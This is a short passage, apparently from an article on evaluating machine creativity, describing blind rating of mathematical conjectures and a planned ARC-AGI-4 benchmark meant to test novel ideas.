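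Problem-posing can also be tested. Mathematicians could rate new conjectures without knowing whether a person or a machine proposed them, then check a few years later which ones had led to further work. The ARC Prize Foundation is working on a related test. Faisal reports that it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. Its designers will need a way to score ideas they have not had themselves, and open-ended work has so far lacked such an automatic check.
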